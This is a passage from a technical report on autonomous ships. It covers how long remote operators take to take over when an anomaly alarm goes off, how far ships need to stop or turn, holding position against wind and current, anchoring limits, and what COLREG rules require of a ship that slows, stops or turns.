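With 32 people spread over eight combinations, each percentage is based on few runs, and the gap between 75% and 100% may be due to one or two people. The broader pattern is better supported, since the time available, the request and the number of ferries (together with the traffic) each had a statistically significant effect on takeover time. The time available had the largest effect.

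A takeover counts as "timely" even if the participant takes control one second before impact, so the researchers also checked whether both boats were still more than 15.4 m away at takeover. That distance is the combined length of the ferry and one boat. Using both criteria, their statistical model estimates the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. The second figure may be too low, because a late takeover could count against a participant twice, once for time and once for distance.

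In the 60-second runs, every participant had control in time, but they kept both boats beyond the study's safe distance of 15.4 m in only a quarter to a third of cases. Some of the close passes were probably unavoidable, because the ferry had stopped to let the first boat go by.

The experiment timed the switch to manual control, not how long participants took to understand the scene. To assess understanding, the researchers interviewed participants about whether they had noticed the danger and whether they had a plan. They also made sure that participants could see and hear the request and told them to keep watching the screens, which made it much easier to notice a problem. The hazard was an ordinary boat that anyone looking at the right part of the screen would recognise, but not everyone would recognise a diver flag tied to a buoy.

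### One ferry or three

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) report in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* that participants performed worse when they had three vessels rather than one, 20 seconds rather than 60, or no decision support system. The number of participants and the factors match those of Cheng and colleagues, and several researchers worked on both papers. The two papers very probably describe the same experiment, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

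Takeovers came too late in 31% of cases with three ferries and 6% with one, averaged over the other conditions in the table. Participants with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, judge the surroundings of each, and decide which one needed help first. They also had 15 other boats to watch, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra ferries from that of extra traffic. A company deciding whether to give an operator two ships or three would need to know both effects.

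Three ships is also far fewer than the ten that some companies might hope to assign to one person. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions.

Two other results from Trondheim are encouraging, but they do not carry over easily to unknown scenes. Navigators and gamers performed about equally well, but a gamer can quickly learn to steer a small ferry away from a boat, whereas recognising a diver flag takes knowledge that navigators have and many gamers lack. Participants who had watched the screens for 30 minutes were not significantly slower than those who had watched for five, but half an hour is short compared with a working shift in which nothing happens for most of the day.

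### Three minutes on a merchant ship

First experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, cited by Christensen and colleagues, suggest that takeover will take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Christensen and colleagues give this as a single takeover time, with no separate figure for understanding the situation. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Trondheim result, where every participant who supervised one ferry and received a takeover request took control within 20 seconds. The vessels and tasks were different, and a participant who switches to manual after 15 seconds may need another 15 to understand the situation in the canal.

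For large ships, the best evidence comes from a survey of 47 people with a master mariner's licence, reported in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues. The survey treated an ordinary crewed ship as if it were autonomous. For the captain, the two are much alike, because a junior officer runs the ship until something goes wrong, then calls the captain, who arrives on the bridge without knowing why they were called. Respondents were asked how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

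| Situation | Time needed (average) | Time available (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 min | – |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

On average, the captains had more than twice as long as they needed, but averages are a poor guide to safety because the slow cases cause the accidents. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time anyone gave was ten. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. The most stressful calls were most often about avoiding a collision, and Wróbel and colleagues suspect that junior officers had called too late.

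Unlike the Trondheim timings, this survey includes the time needed to understand the situation, but it combines that with the time taken to walk to the bridge. Respondents may also misremember how many minutes passed during an emergency years ago.

A remote operator would already be near the controls and wouldn't have to walk to the bridge. However, the captains could look out of the window, and they had a colleague on the bridge who had been watching the scene and could explain it. A remote operator lacks both advantages. Of the 37 captains who rated their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages, and 11 found the alarms ineffective. So three minutes could be too long or too short for a remote operations centre, and the survey can't show which.

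It applies more directly to a different arrangement that Wróbel and colleagues describe, in which a small crew stays aboard without keeping a constant watch and the software calls someone when it needs help. Many ships already run their engine rooms this way at night, with the duty engineer asleep in a cabin. On such a ship, the takeover time includes the walk to the bridge, and the person who arrives may find nobody there to brief them.

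### When the object is strange

None of these figures comes from a trial in which people had to interpret something unfamiliar. Christensen and colleagues' diver-flag sessions come closer, but they did not test speed.

An operator will probably take longer to take over in an unknown scene, because they have to identify an object that the perception system could not, often from the same camera picture. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes six participants who monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships from a prototype shore station built on a full ship's bridge system. It lists the limits of human perception among the main remaining difficulties, even with technical components that designers assume to be reliable. A clear request to take over gets the operator to look but does little to overcome those limits. The operator may look straight at a blue buoy and see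 nothing wrong.

An operator may also take control too early. Suppose the ferry is holding position near the flag, and the operator takes the joystick after five seconds, sees an open channel and drives ahead. The operator would have ended the fallback manoeuvre before anyone understood why it began, yet a trial that timed only the switch to manual would record an excellent result. Designers can reduce the risk of early takeover by letting the fallback continue after the operator acknowledges the alarm, until the operator deliberately takes control.

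### What the times mean for the ship's first action

At 5 knots, the ferry reaches a kayak-sized object 60 m ahead in 23 seconds. Even if Shyshova's figure of just over 20 seconds were the whole takeover time, the operator would have almost no time left to turn or stop. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the ferry does before the operator takes over.

The cargo ship has more time. At 12 knots, it comes within 1,000 m of the capsized yacht in a little under five minutes. That is long enough for the average captain in the survey, but not for the nine who needed five minutes or for anyone slower. If the ship drops to 6 knots at once, it has over nine and a half minutes, enough for all but the slowest captains. Slowing down immediately makes the handover much more dependable, even on a ship that cannot stop and wait.

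Takeover time also affects how useful a vision-language model is. At low effort, GPT-5 took 17 seconds to choose a path. If the operator understands the scene after 20 seconds, the ship follows the model's choice for three seconds. If the operator needs three minutes, the ship follows it for more than two and a half minutes, long enough for the ferry to come to serious harm or avoid it. Anyone who expects fast takeovers has little reason to accept the model's extra complexity, but if takeovers are likely to be slow, what the ship does in the meantime matters a lot, whether a model or a fixed rule chooses it.

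However, stopping is not always the safest fallback when an operator is slow to take over. In the Trondheim experiment, the ferry stopped for one boat, which put it in the path of a second. A fallback manoeuvre that lasts three minutes has to stay safe as the surroundings change, so the ship's collision avoidance needs to keep working throughout.

### Better displays and earlier alarms

Most of the participants used early prototypes or ordinary bridge equipment, so defenders of the handover can argue that better tools should shorten these times.

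The Trondheim experiment gives this reply some support. When participants had three ferries and 20 seconds to respond, an on-screen request to take over raised the share of timely takeovers from none to three-quarters. This is a large effect, though again from few runs. The request mainly helped participants notice which ferry needed them. An alarm from an anomaly monitor would do the same for unknown scenes, but if the alarm did not go off, the operator would face the conditions in the bottom row of the table.

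There is less evidence that displays can speed up understanding. Operators in the diver-flag sessions asked for display changes that might well save time, but nobody compared the old display with a new one. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe suggests running an up-to-date copy of the ship's decision software in the control centre to keep the operator aware of the situation, but gives no results. The copy would probably help most when the operator needs to know what the software is about to do, but if the ship's software has mistaken a diver flag for a buoy, the copy will make the same mistake.

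In the survey, captains got more out of a colleague's explanation than out of alarms. A remote operations centre could therefore have a second person look at the scene as soon as the monitor goes off and brief whoever takes control. This would need more staff, whereas companies hope to save on staff by giving each operator several ships.

An earlier alarm gives the operator more time to take over, without making the takeover itself any faster. If the ferry's monitor reacted to the strange object at 150 m instead of 60 m, the ferry would be 58 seconds away instead of 23. In Trondheim, when operators had 60 seconds instead of 20, they always took over in time, with or without a request and with one ferry or three. Of the available improvements, extra time has the best evidence. Slowing down can also give the operator more time, even when the object is too small for the camera to pick out at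 150 m. A more sensitive monitor may go off earlier too, but with more false alarms.

### Trials that could settle the question

A company that wants to show its operators have the "ample time" that IMO asks for would need a harder test than any of these. Participants should supervise ships for hours, with routine work to do, and then meet, without warning, a strange scene they have not seen in training. Some participants should supervise one ship and others three or ten, with the same traffic around each ship, so that the effect of supervising more ships can be separated from the effect of more traffic.

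Researchers testing remote takeover should record at least three moments: when the operator first looks at the right picture, when they take control, and when they can correctly say what the hazard is. To find the third, the researchers could pause the simulation at different points and ask the operator to identify the hazard. They should also record whether the operator's first command made the situation safer. If most operators take control after ten seconds but understand the scene only after ninety, the ship needs a fallback manoeuvre that can last at least ninety seconds.

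Each participant in such a trial gives only one clean result, because after one diver flag they will be looking out for the next strange thing. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of operators succeed within a given time limit, a company would need 59 participants if all of them succeeded (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), or 93 if one failed. Those figures cover one scene and one number of ships. Testing that scene with one, three and ten ships would take 177 people even if nobody failed.

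Remote operations centres that already supervise ships could gather some of this evidence more cheaply by logging every real alarm, the moment of takeover and the operator's explanation of the scene. The experience-building phase for the MASS Code would be a good time to pool those records. Most alarms would presumably come from harmless scenes, so the logs would be better evidence of how quickly operators respond on an ordinary day than of how well they recognise a diver flag.

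## Whether the ship can stop and stay where it stops

An operator may need from twenty seconds to several minutes to take over, and the simplest thing the ship can do in the meantime is stop and wait. This works only if it can stop before reaching the unrecognised object and then stay roughly where it stopped. The ferry can usually do both, but the cargo ship may not be able to do either.

### Why ships stop slowly

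Ships have no brakes. Supertankers needed miles to stop, so Jaeger, in *The Braking of Large Vessels*, tested flaps that move out from the sides of the hull. Merchant ships still stop by running the propeller in reverse, which takes time to start and then has to overcome the momentum of thousands of tonnes.

IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) give a formula for the stopping distance *S*, in ship lengths:

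*S* = *A* ln(1 + *B*) + *C*

*A* reflects how heavy the ship is compared with the drag of its hull. Typical values are 5 to 8 for a cargo ship and 14 to 16 for a very large crude oil tanker. *B* is the hull's resistance just before the manoeuvre divided by the reverse thrust, usually 0.6 to 1.0 with a diesel engine. *C* is half the distance the ship would cover at its original speed while the propeller builds up full reverse thrust.

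The logarithm comes from the equation of motion, which Varyani and Krishnankutty, in *Stopping manoeuvre of high speed vessels fitted with screw and waterjet propulsion*, set out for a ship on a straight path. Once the reverse thrust *T* is constant,

*m v* (d*v*/d*s*) = −*T* − *R*₀(*v*/*v*₀)²

where *m* is the ship's mass plus an allowance for the water it carries along, *s* is the distance travelled, and *R*₀ is the resistance at the original speed *v*₀. Solving for the distance at which *v* reaches zero gives (*m v*₀² / 2*R*₀) ln(1 + *R*₀/*T*). Dividing by the ship's length turns this into the first term of IMO's formula.

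If the 150 m cargo ship is travelling at 12 knots and takes a minute to develop full reverse thrust, *C* is 1.2. At the unfavourable end of the typical ranges (*A* = 8, *B* = 1), the ship needs 6.8 lengths, or about 1,020 m, to stop. At the favourable end (*A* = 5, *B* = 0.6), it needs about 540 m. A hull as full as a products tanker's (*A* = 13, with *B* = 1) would need about 1,540 m.

At 6 knots, *B* falls to a quarter and *C* to half, so the 1,020 m drops to about 360 m.

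However, slowing to 6 knots also takes time. If the ship stops its engine and coasts, the same equation with *T* = 0 gives 4 to 6.5 minutes, over 1.0 to 1.7 km. (Drag from the idle propeller would shorten this slightly.) The earlier examples assumed that the ship slowed instantly, which gave the operator more than nine and a half minutes before the ship came within 1,000 m of the capsized yacht. If the ship coasts, the operator has seven to eight minutes, which is still much more than the five or so available at full speed.

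### What reversing does to the steering

Reverse thrust slows the ship faster but makes it harder to steer. A propeller turning ahead drives water onto the rudder. In reverse, it disrupts that flow and also pushes the stern sideways. This usually swings the bow to starboard on a ship with an ordinary right-handed propeller.

IMO notes that a real ship will veer to one side during the manoeuvre. The curved path adds drag and shortens the stopping distance, so the formula gives the longest likely distance. But the sideways movement depends heavily on the wind and on how the ship was moving beforehand. The wind has more influence when it is fast compared with the ship, so control is worst just before the ship stops. Varyani and Krishnankutty cite experiments and simulations in which ships with controllable-pitch propellers, whose blades swivel to reverse the thrust, were less stable while stopping,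 particularly in wind.

Stopping performance also varies widely in full-scale trials. *The Stopping Behaviour of Large Tankers* reports tests on several 250,000-tonne tankers with the same main dimensions, and on some tankers of 390,000 tonnes. Weather and chance affected the results so strongly that a single trial could hardly serve as a general measure of how a ship stops. The paper also concludes that, at least for large tankers, a stopping manoeuvre from full ahead is a poor way to stop quickly and under control.

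Starkey's *Simulated comparison of manoeuvres* modelled the loaded *Bro Axel*, a ship the same length as the example cargo ship, from the point where it met a fishing vessel at close quarters in a channel. With the engine full astern, the ship travelled 262 m, left the channel and ran aground at about 2 knots. With the rudder hard to starboard and the engine full ahead, it stayed in deep water, at the southern limit of the channel. This is one simulated encounter, but in general, running the engine full ahead sends more water past the rudder, which strengthens its turning effect.

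Load and water depth also affect how a ship stops. A lightly loaded ship has less momentum, but its propeller may sit too close to the surface to push well. Shallow water adds resistance. At the same engine setting, Starkey's model makes 12.8 knots in deep water and 11.3 knots with little water under the keel. Ships also tend to turn more widely in shallow water. A stopping distance measured in deep water is therefore an uncertain guide to a harbour approach.

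### The 15-length limit

The international benchmark for stopping is IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, resolution MSC.137(76), adopted in 2002. A ship ordered full astern from test speed, which is close to normal full speed, should stop within 15 ship lengths, measured along its path. A maritime authority may raise this limit where a very large displacement makes it impracticable, but never beyond 20 lengths.

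The standards are recommendations for ships built from 2004 onwards. They cover ships at least 100 m long, plus chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length, and assume a fully loaded ship in calm, deep water. IMO's formula gives a 300 m steam-turbine tanker a stopping distance of 15.5 ship lengths, so the exception is mainly for large tankers.

For the example cargo ship, the limit of 15 lengths is 2,250 m, more than twice the 1,020 m that the formula gives. Most cargo ships should stop well within that limit, especially from 12 knots, but designers can't count on that without trial results for their own ship. The standards don't apply to the ferry, so its builders have to measure its stopping distance themselves.

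### How early the alarm has to come

A ship can stop in time only if the monitor flags the scene far enough ahead:

flagging distance > speed × (alarm delay + decision time) + stopping distance + margin

The first term is the distance the ship covers before it starts to brake. At full speed, the cargo ship covers 123 m in 20 seconds and the ferry covers 51 m.

Suppose the ferry stops in 15 m and keeps a margin of 10 m. The cargo ship's margin is 200 m, because a camera on a bridge near the stern may be more than 100 m behind the bow. The table gives the flagging distance each ship needs. The last column gives the distance for a hard turn instead of a stop, based on IMO's limit of 4.5 ship lengths (675 m) for how far a ship may travel forward while turning through 90°.

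| Delay before acting | Ferry stops | Cargo ship stops (formula, 1,020 m) | Cargo ship stops (IMO limit, 2,250 m) | Cargo ship turns (IMO limit, 675 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 1,230 m | 2,460 m | 890 m |
| 20 s | 76 m | 1,340 m | 2,570 m | 1,000 m |
| 60 s | 179 m | 1,590 m | 2,820 m | 1,250 m |

Whether the ferry can stop in time depends almost entirely on how soon it starts braking. With a kayak-sized object 60 m ahead, it has to start within about 13 seconds, which is too soon to wait for most operators or for the better vision-language models. If it brakes automatically two seconds after the object comes into view, 30 m is enough.

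The capsized yacht is 2,780 m from the cargo ship. A ship that stops in 1,020 m can wait just over four minutes before reversing its engine, but one that only just meets IMO's stopping standard can wait less than a minute.

### What the camera can see at that distance

How far away a camera can pick out a small object depends on the lens, the light and the waves, but geometry gives a rough idea. An object's width in the image, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and assume, generously, that software needs the object to be 10 pixels wide:

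| Object | Width | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer's head | 0.25 m | 25 m |
| Diver flag | 0.5 m | 50 m |
| Kayak, seen end-on | 0.6 m | 60 m |
| Capsized yacht, seen side-on | 10 m | 1,000 m |

A monitor that scores the whole picture may need the object to be larger still, since a few pixels barely change the score.

On these figures, the ferry can stop in time for the flag and the kayak, provided it brakes automatically. It can't stop in time for the swimmer, because it needs 30 m and has 25 m. At 3 knots it would need only about 19 m, so where people swim, the ferry should already be going slower before any alarm.

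The cargo ship would detect the yacht at 1,000 m. Even if it reverses its engine within two seconds, it needs 1,230 m to stop with its margin intact. A hard turn after the same delay needs 890 m, so the ship would have to turn rather than stop to clear the yacht. To flag the yacht at 1.5 nautical miles, the ship needs a lens with nearly three times the focal length, which narrows its view. It cannot stop or turn in time for a swimmer it first detects at 25 m.

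A ship also needs room to turn. One at the limit of IMO's standard may need 750 m of water to one side to reverse its heading, and its stern swings out the other way as the turn begins. An early warning allows a gentler turn. With the rudder at only 10°, a ship that meets the standard changes heading by 10° within 375 m, then moves about 175 m sideways for every kilometre it travels on the new heading.

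Slowing down makes stopping more favourable relative to turning, because a ship's stopping distance falls steeply with speed while the distance it needs to turn changes little. With the values used here, the two distances are equal at about 9 knots, and at 6 knots the cargo ship can stop in 360 m but may still need 675 m to turn. A cargo ship that gets a distant alarm therefore has good reason to slow down first, even if the plan is not to stop, because it can then either stop or turn if the object turns out to be closer or larger than it seemed.

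### Holding position in wind and current

Once the ship has stopped, wind and current start to move it. The force of either is roughly

*F* = ½ *ρ C A V*²

where *ρ* is the density of the air or water, *A* the area it pushes on, *V* its speed and *C* a factor that depends on shape, taken here as 1. Because the speed is squared, a gust that takes the wind from 10 to 14 m per second doubles the force.

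Suppose the ferry has 25 m² of side above the water and 6 m² below, and its thrusters can push sideways with 2 kilonewtons (kN). A 10 m/s wind on the side produces about 1.5 kN, and a 0.5 m/s current about 0.8 kN. The ferry can hold its position against either one alone, but it will drift if both come from the same side. It could turn to present a smaller area if the software is free to choose the heading. Its operating limits should also allow for the loss of a thruster.

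Starkey's 150 m ship has a bow thruster, which the example cargo ship lacks, with a nominal force of 137 kN. A 12 m/s wind on the ship's side produces about the same force, but the thruster can't hold the ship sideways to that wind because it pushes only at the bow, and the stern would swing downwind. With the bow into the wind, the wind's force drops to about 56 kN, and the main propeller can push against it. Øie and colleagues expected their cargo ships to stay in place this way.

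Currents are a harder problem than wind because water is about 800 times denser than air. A one-knot current across the same ship exerts about 185 kN, as much as a 14 m/s wind on its side. A ship pointing into the wind will therefore move sideways if a current runs across it. It can hold position when wind and current are weak or come from about the same direction.

The ferry may not have to hold position for long. Christensen and colleagues told their test operators to take control and start bringing the vessel to the closest dock. Under that plan, the ferry has to hold position only until the operator is ready, with a reserve for slow takeovers.

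### Drifting towards the shore

A ship that stops its propellers can wait only until it drifts onto the nearest danger. If the ferry drifts at 0.3 m per second towards a quay 100 m away, it has about five and a half minutes. If the cargo ship drifts at 0.5 m per second towards a shoal one nautical mile away, it has about an hour. The cargo ship is less manoeuvrable, but it may be able to drift for longer because it has more room, if other traffic permits.

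The cruise ship *Viking Sky* had much less time when it lost all propulsion and steering in a storm on 23 March 2019, with 1,374 people on board, off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast. The crew did not choose to stop. The engines shut down because of too little lubricating oil in the tanks combined with the ship's motion.

The Viking Sky blacked out at 13:58 and its captain sent a Mayday at 14:00, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024). The crew lowered both anchors a few minutes later, but the ship dragged them along the seabed and drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots, passing over a rock charted at a depth of 10 m. After 39 minutes both propulsion motors were working again, and the ship was within its own length of running aground. At 4 knots, a ship drifts nearly 5 km in that time.

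The accident is poor evidence about the risk of choosing to stop. A ship that stops for a strange object normally still has working engines and can move off again. It is also unlikely to be in an average wind of 24 m/s and waves of 8 to 9 m when its perception system flags a scene as unfamiliar.

The accident is better evidence about what happens if power doesn't come back. The crew had never practised recovering from a blackout with no standby generator, and the engines had to be reset in a particular order, with some of the resets done at the engine itself. An operator ashore could not have done those resets with nobody aboard. The first tug and the first rescue helicopter arrived after the ship would have grounded if power had not returned. If an autonomous ship stops its propellers to protect people in the water, it should therefore keep its generators running so that it can restore thrust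 within seconds.

### What anchors can do

*Viking Sky*'s anchors failed at a job that the rules don't require anchors to do. IACS's *Anchoring Equipment* (2021), the classification societies' common requirement, covers equipment for temporary mooring in a harbour or sheltered area. This equipment is not meant to stop a moving or drifting ship, or to hold one off an exposed coast in rough weather. The earlier version that NSIA quotes has the same restriction.

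The design calculation assumes a wind of 25 m/s, slightly more than the average while *Viking Sky* was drifting. It also assumes sheltered water and a seabed that holds an anchor well, whereas *Viking Sky* was already moving in heavy seas. When the crew later raised the port anchor, they found that its flukes, the parts that dig in, had torn off. A wind limit alone is therefore a bad rule for deciding when an autonomous ship may anchor.

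Depth is another limit, because the same calculation assumes that the ship lets out six to ten times as much chain as the water is deep. *Viking Sky* had ten shackles out on each anchor, about 275 m, which is enough for 46 m of water at six times the depth. IACS (2020) also has recommendations for anchoring in deep, unsheltered water down to 120 m, with chain at least three to four times as long as the water is deep. They assume winds of no more than 14 m/s, currents of 1.54 m/s (3 knots) and waves of 3 m. According to Lloyd's Register (2018), these recommendations are voluntary and meant for ships of at least 135 m. The example cargo ship is long enough, but its owner may not have fitted the recommended heavier equipment.

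Anchoring is also too slow to be a first response. The ship has to be almost stationary before it drops the anchor, so it must first cover its full stopping distance, then pay out the chain and check that the anchor holds. DNV's *Anchor losses are on a negative trend* reports that in most cases of lost anchors, conditions had exceeded the criteria for safe anchoring, and that there is a general lack of awareness of the loads the equipment is designed for. Software could do better than a hurried crew because it can check depth, wind and current against stored limits before it drops the anchor.

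### Where holding position is a sound first response

Holding position makes sense as the first response for a small, slow vessel with thrusters at both ends, in sheltered water, when wind and current are within limits its builders have tested. It makes sense for the harbour ferry as long as the ferry brakes automatically and nobody is in the water close to its thrusters. It can also make sense for a larger car ferry on a fjord, though that ferry needs more warning, and for an offshore vessel with dynamic positioning, even in open water.

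The example cargo ship in its lane should first slow down and, if there is room, turn, rather than stop. It can stop later, in a place where it can drift safely for an hour or where the water is shallow and sheltered enough to anchor.

The doubtful cases lie in between, such as a coastal cargo ship with a bow thruster in a wide but tidal harbour approach. Four kinds of measurement would settle most of them:

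- stopping distance and sideways movement from several speeds, loaded and light, in deep and shallow water, with enough repeats to show the spread
- the distance at which the ship's own monitor first reacts to a flag, a swimmer and a low hull, in glare and waves as well as on a clear day
- the strongest combinations of wind and current in which the ship can hold position, with all thrusters working and with the most important one off
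- drift speed with the propellers stopped, and the time needed to restore thrust with nobody aboard

Some data on stopping already exist. A merchant ship's manoeuvring information should include stopping distances from several speeds, loaded and in ballast, although some of these are estimates. The most urgent need is probably for data on the distances at which the monitor reacts, because without them nobody can tell whether a ship that stops in 1,020 m would stop in time.

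## What a slowing, stopped or turning ship owes other traffic

A ship that stops well clear of a strange object can still collide with the vessel behind it, whose officers know nothing about the alarm.

IMO's MASS Code gives an autonomous ship no privilege over conventional ships (paragraph 8.1.1), so other vessels don't have to make allowances when it fails to recognise a scene. IMO also asks that the ship's action to avoid one collision not create another situation with an intolerable risk to other ships (paragraph 16.4.3).

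### What COLREG requires of a ship in doubt

Several COLREG rules deal with doubt, although COLREG does not mention anomaly monitors. Its text appears in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

Under Rule 5, every vessel must keep a lookout by sight and hearing, and by any other available means that suit the conditions. If glare blinds the cameras, the ship loses its lookout by sight, even if radar and AIS still work. *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports significant industry discussion about whether unmanned ships can strictly comply with this rule.

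Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can stop within a distance that suits the circumstances. A ship using radar must allow for small vessels and floating objects that the radar may not detect in time. In the orange haze, the example cargo ship is only in a degraded state and its approved documents let it continue on radar and AIS, but that doesn't make 12 knots a safe speed if there may be kayaks about.

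Under Rule 7, a ship in any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially from radar, so the ship should not dismiss a pale shape in the camera picture because radar shows no echo. Most of the steering rules concern encounters between vessels. The shape may not be a vessel, but the ship should treat it as one until somebody identifies it.

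Rule 8 is the best support in COLREG for slowing down after an alarm. It requires a ship to slow or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or to gain time to assess the situation. Where circumstances allow, it also requires changes of course or speed to be large enough for other ships to notice by eye or on radar, and it discourages a series of small changes. A ship that slowed from 12 knots to 11, then 9, then 7 as its anomaly score rose would gain time, but other ships nearby would struggle to tell what it was doing.

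Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. It does not excuse a ship for neglecting a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or special circumstances. An alarm by itself is weak evidence of immediate danger, much weaker than a large heat source 200 m ahead on an infrared camera.

Under Rule 9, a vessel less than 20 m long must not impede one that can navigate safely only within a narrow channel. If the harbour ferry is that small, it shouldn't hold position in the middle of the channel while a deep-draught ship approaches. It should wait at the edge, or back out if it has already entered.

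The ferry also keeps the same duties when it stops. COLREG defines "underway" as not anchored, moored or aground, so a ferry holding position with its thrusters is still a power-driven vessel underway. It may have to give way to a boat approaching from starboard.

### Crossing another ship's path

Suppose the cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots, and a second ship approaches from the west at the same speed. Each is two nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they would collide in ten minutes. The second ship is the give-way vessel under Rule 15 because the cargo ship is on its starboard side. It turns 30° to starboard to pass astern. Just then, something ahead triggers the cargo ship's monitor.

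In the opposite case, the second ship comes from the east and holds its course, and the cargo ship has to keep clear. The table gives the closest distance between the ships in each case, treating them as points and assuming that turns take effect at once. The cargo ship needs several minutes to coast down to 6 knots, and 1,020 m to stop.

| Cargo ship's response | As stand-on vessel | As give-way vessel |
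|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,350 m | Collision |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 2,600 m | 1,350 m |
| Coast down to 6 knots | 550–700 m | 1,200–1,400 m |
| Stop | 470 m | 2,700 m |

As the stand-on vessel, the cargo ship must keep its course and speed under Rule 17. The other ship has chosen a course that will pass astern if the cargo ship keeps making 12 knots, and slowing down would roughly halve the gap between them. If the cargo ship averaged 4.4 knots over the next eleven and a half minutes, the two would collide. If it stopped, the other ship would pass 470 m ahead of it instead of well astern.

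Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act once the other is clearly failing to keep clear, and requires it to act when the other can no longer avoid a collision alone. Neither exception covers a strange object ahead. A stand-on vessel that slows anyway has to rely on Rule 8 if it needs time to assess the situation, or on Rule 2 if the danger is immediate. It is arguable whether Rule 8 justifies slowing here. The rule is mandatory and applies in any visibility, but Rule 17 was written for encounters between a stand-on vessel and one that must give way, and the other ship is relying on it.

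Turning to starboard still departs from Rule 17, but it is much safer. It nearly doubles the distance between the ships, and an officer on the other ship can see the change of heading quickly. A 30° turn to port would put the ships back on a collision course. The other ship's officer expects the cargo ship to continue, and continuing is right if an operator can rule out danger in time. But if the object is 1.5 nautical miles ahead, the cargo ship can't wait for the encounter to finish, because it will reach the object in seven and a half minutes, before the other ship has crossed astern.

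As the give-way vessel, the cargo ship has more freedom. It must take early and substantial action and avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if it can, but it may turn, slow or stop to do so. It may not hold its course and speed, because an alarm does not suspend the duty to keep clear. If the strange object lies to starboard, slowing deals with both the other ship and the object, whereas turning to starboard would take the cargo ship towards the object.

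Slowing is hard for other ships to see. A ship that coasts loses speed so gradually that an officer on the stand-on vessel may decide it isn't acting and start their own manoeuvre. If there is room, turning early and clearly, then slowing, would be easier to recognise. Reversing the engine slows the ship faster than coasting, and the ship can signal it with three short blasts on the whistle.

### In a traffic lane

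Under Rule 10, a ship using a traffic separation scheme (a set of one-way lanes with a zone or line between them) must travel in the general direction of traffic. If it leaves from the side of a lane, it should do so at as small an angle to the traffic flow as practicable. It should avoid anchoring in the scheme if it can.

A ship coming up from behind must keep clear under Rule 13, even if the ship ahead slows down unexpectedly. Suppose a 300 m tanker is one nautical mile behind the cargo ship, and the tanker is making 14 knots and the cargo ship 12. If the cargo ship continues, the tanker catches up in half an hour. If the cargo ship coasts down to 6 knots, the tanker catches up in about nine minutes. If the cargo ship stops, the tanker reaches it in about six and a half minutes, after travelling 2,900 m. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship that long up to 4,500 m to stop from close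 to full speed, so the tanker may have to turn, and there may be other ships beside it.

The rules put most of the responsibility on the tanker, but the cargo ship has created the problem. If the cargo ship slows moderately and gives a radio warning, the tanker's officers have time to plan. A full stop makes sense only if the cargo ship has nowhere to turn and the object ahead is more dangerous than the traffic behind.

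Turning within the lane keeps the ship moving with the traffic, but the operator or software first has to check for ships overtaking it. At 12 knots, a ship one nautical mile from the lane's outer edge takes 29 minutes to leave the lane if it turns by 10°. A 30° turn gets it out in ten minutes, but it crosses the path of any ship coming up on that side more sharply.

Entering the separation zone on the other side is a last resort. Rule 10 normally allows a ship that is not crossing, joining or leaving a lane to enter the zone only for fishing or, in an emergency, to avoid immediate danger. A confirmed fire ahead could qualify as such an emergency, but an unexplained alarm probably could not, so a designer shouldn't make the zone the default place to go.

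Continuing complies best with the lane rules and surprises nobody. It is reasonable while an operator examines a distant object, as long as the ship can still turn or stop afterwards. The ship would still have to meet Rule 6, which may itself require it to slow down.

### In fog

When ships can't see each other in or near fog, Rule 19 replaces the crossing rules, and neither ship has to stand on. Slowing is then much easier to justify, because no other ship is entitled to expect a steady speed. Every power-driven vessel must have its engines ready to manoeuvre at once. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently ahead, or can't avoid a close encounter with a vessel ahead, must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, and stop if necessary.

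For the cargo ship, that could mean slowing to 6 knots, at which it can stop in about 360 m. If visibility is a quarter of a nautical mile (463 m), the ship could stop from 6 knots, but not from 12, before reaching a stationary object that it sees at the limit of visibility, provided it reverses its engine within about half a minute.

Turning is riskier in fog because the other ship may appear only as a radar echo. A ship that detects another by radar alone should avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel. It should also avoid turning towards a vessel beside or behind it. The ship may stop, and a stopped ship sounds two prolonged blasts at least every two minutes. Keeping the same speed in fog with an unexplained alarm is hard to justify.

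COLREG defines restricted visibility by conditions such as fog, snow and heavy rain, so a dazzled camera on a clear day does not put a ship in restricted visibility. Two vessels are in sight of each other if one is visible from the other. Officers on nearby ships can still see the cargo ship even if its own cameras pick up little, and they will expect it to follow the ordinary crossing rules.

According to MarineLink, courts have held that vessels are in sight of each other only when observed with the human eye, and it is unclear whether detection by an infrared camera would count. On a strict reading, two uncrewed ships could never be in sight of each other. In clear weather, neither the crossing rules nor Rule 19 would then apply to them, only the general rules on lookout, speed and avoiding action. Authorities could close this gap by accepting an operator watching a camera feed, or detection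 by approved software, as visual observation.

### Stationary ships do get hit

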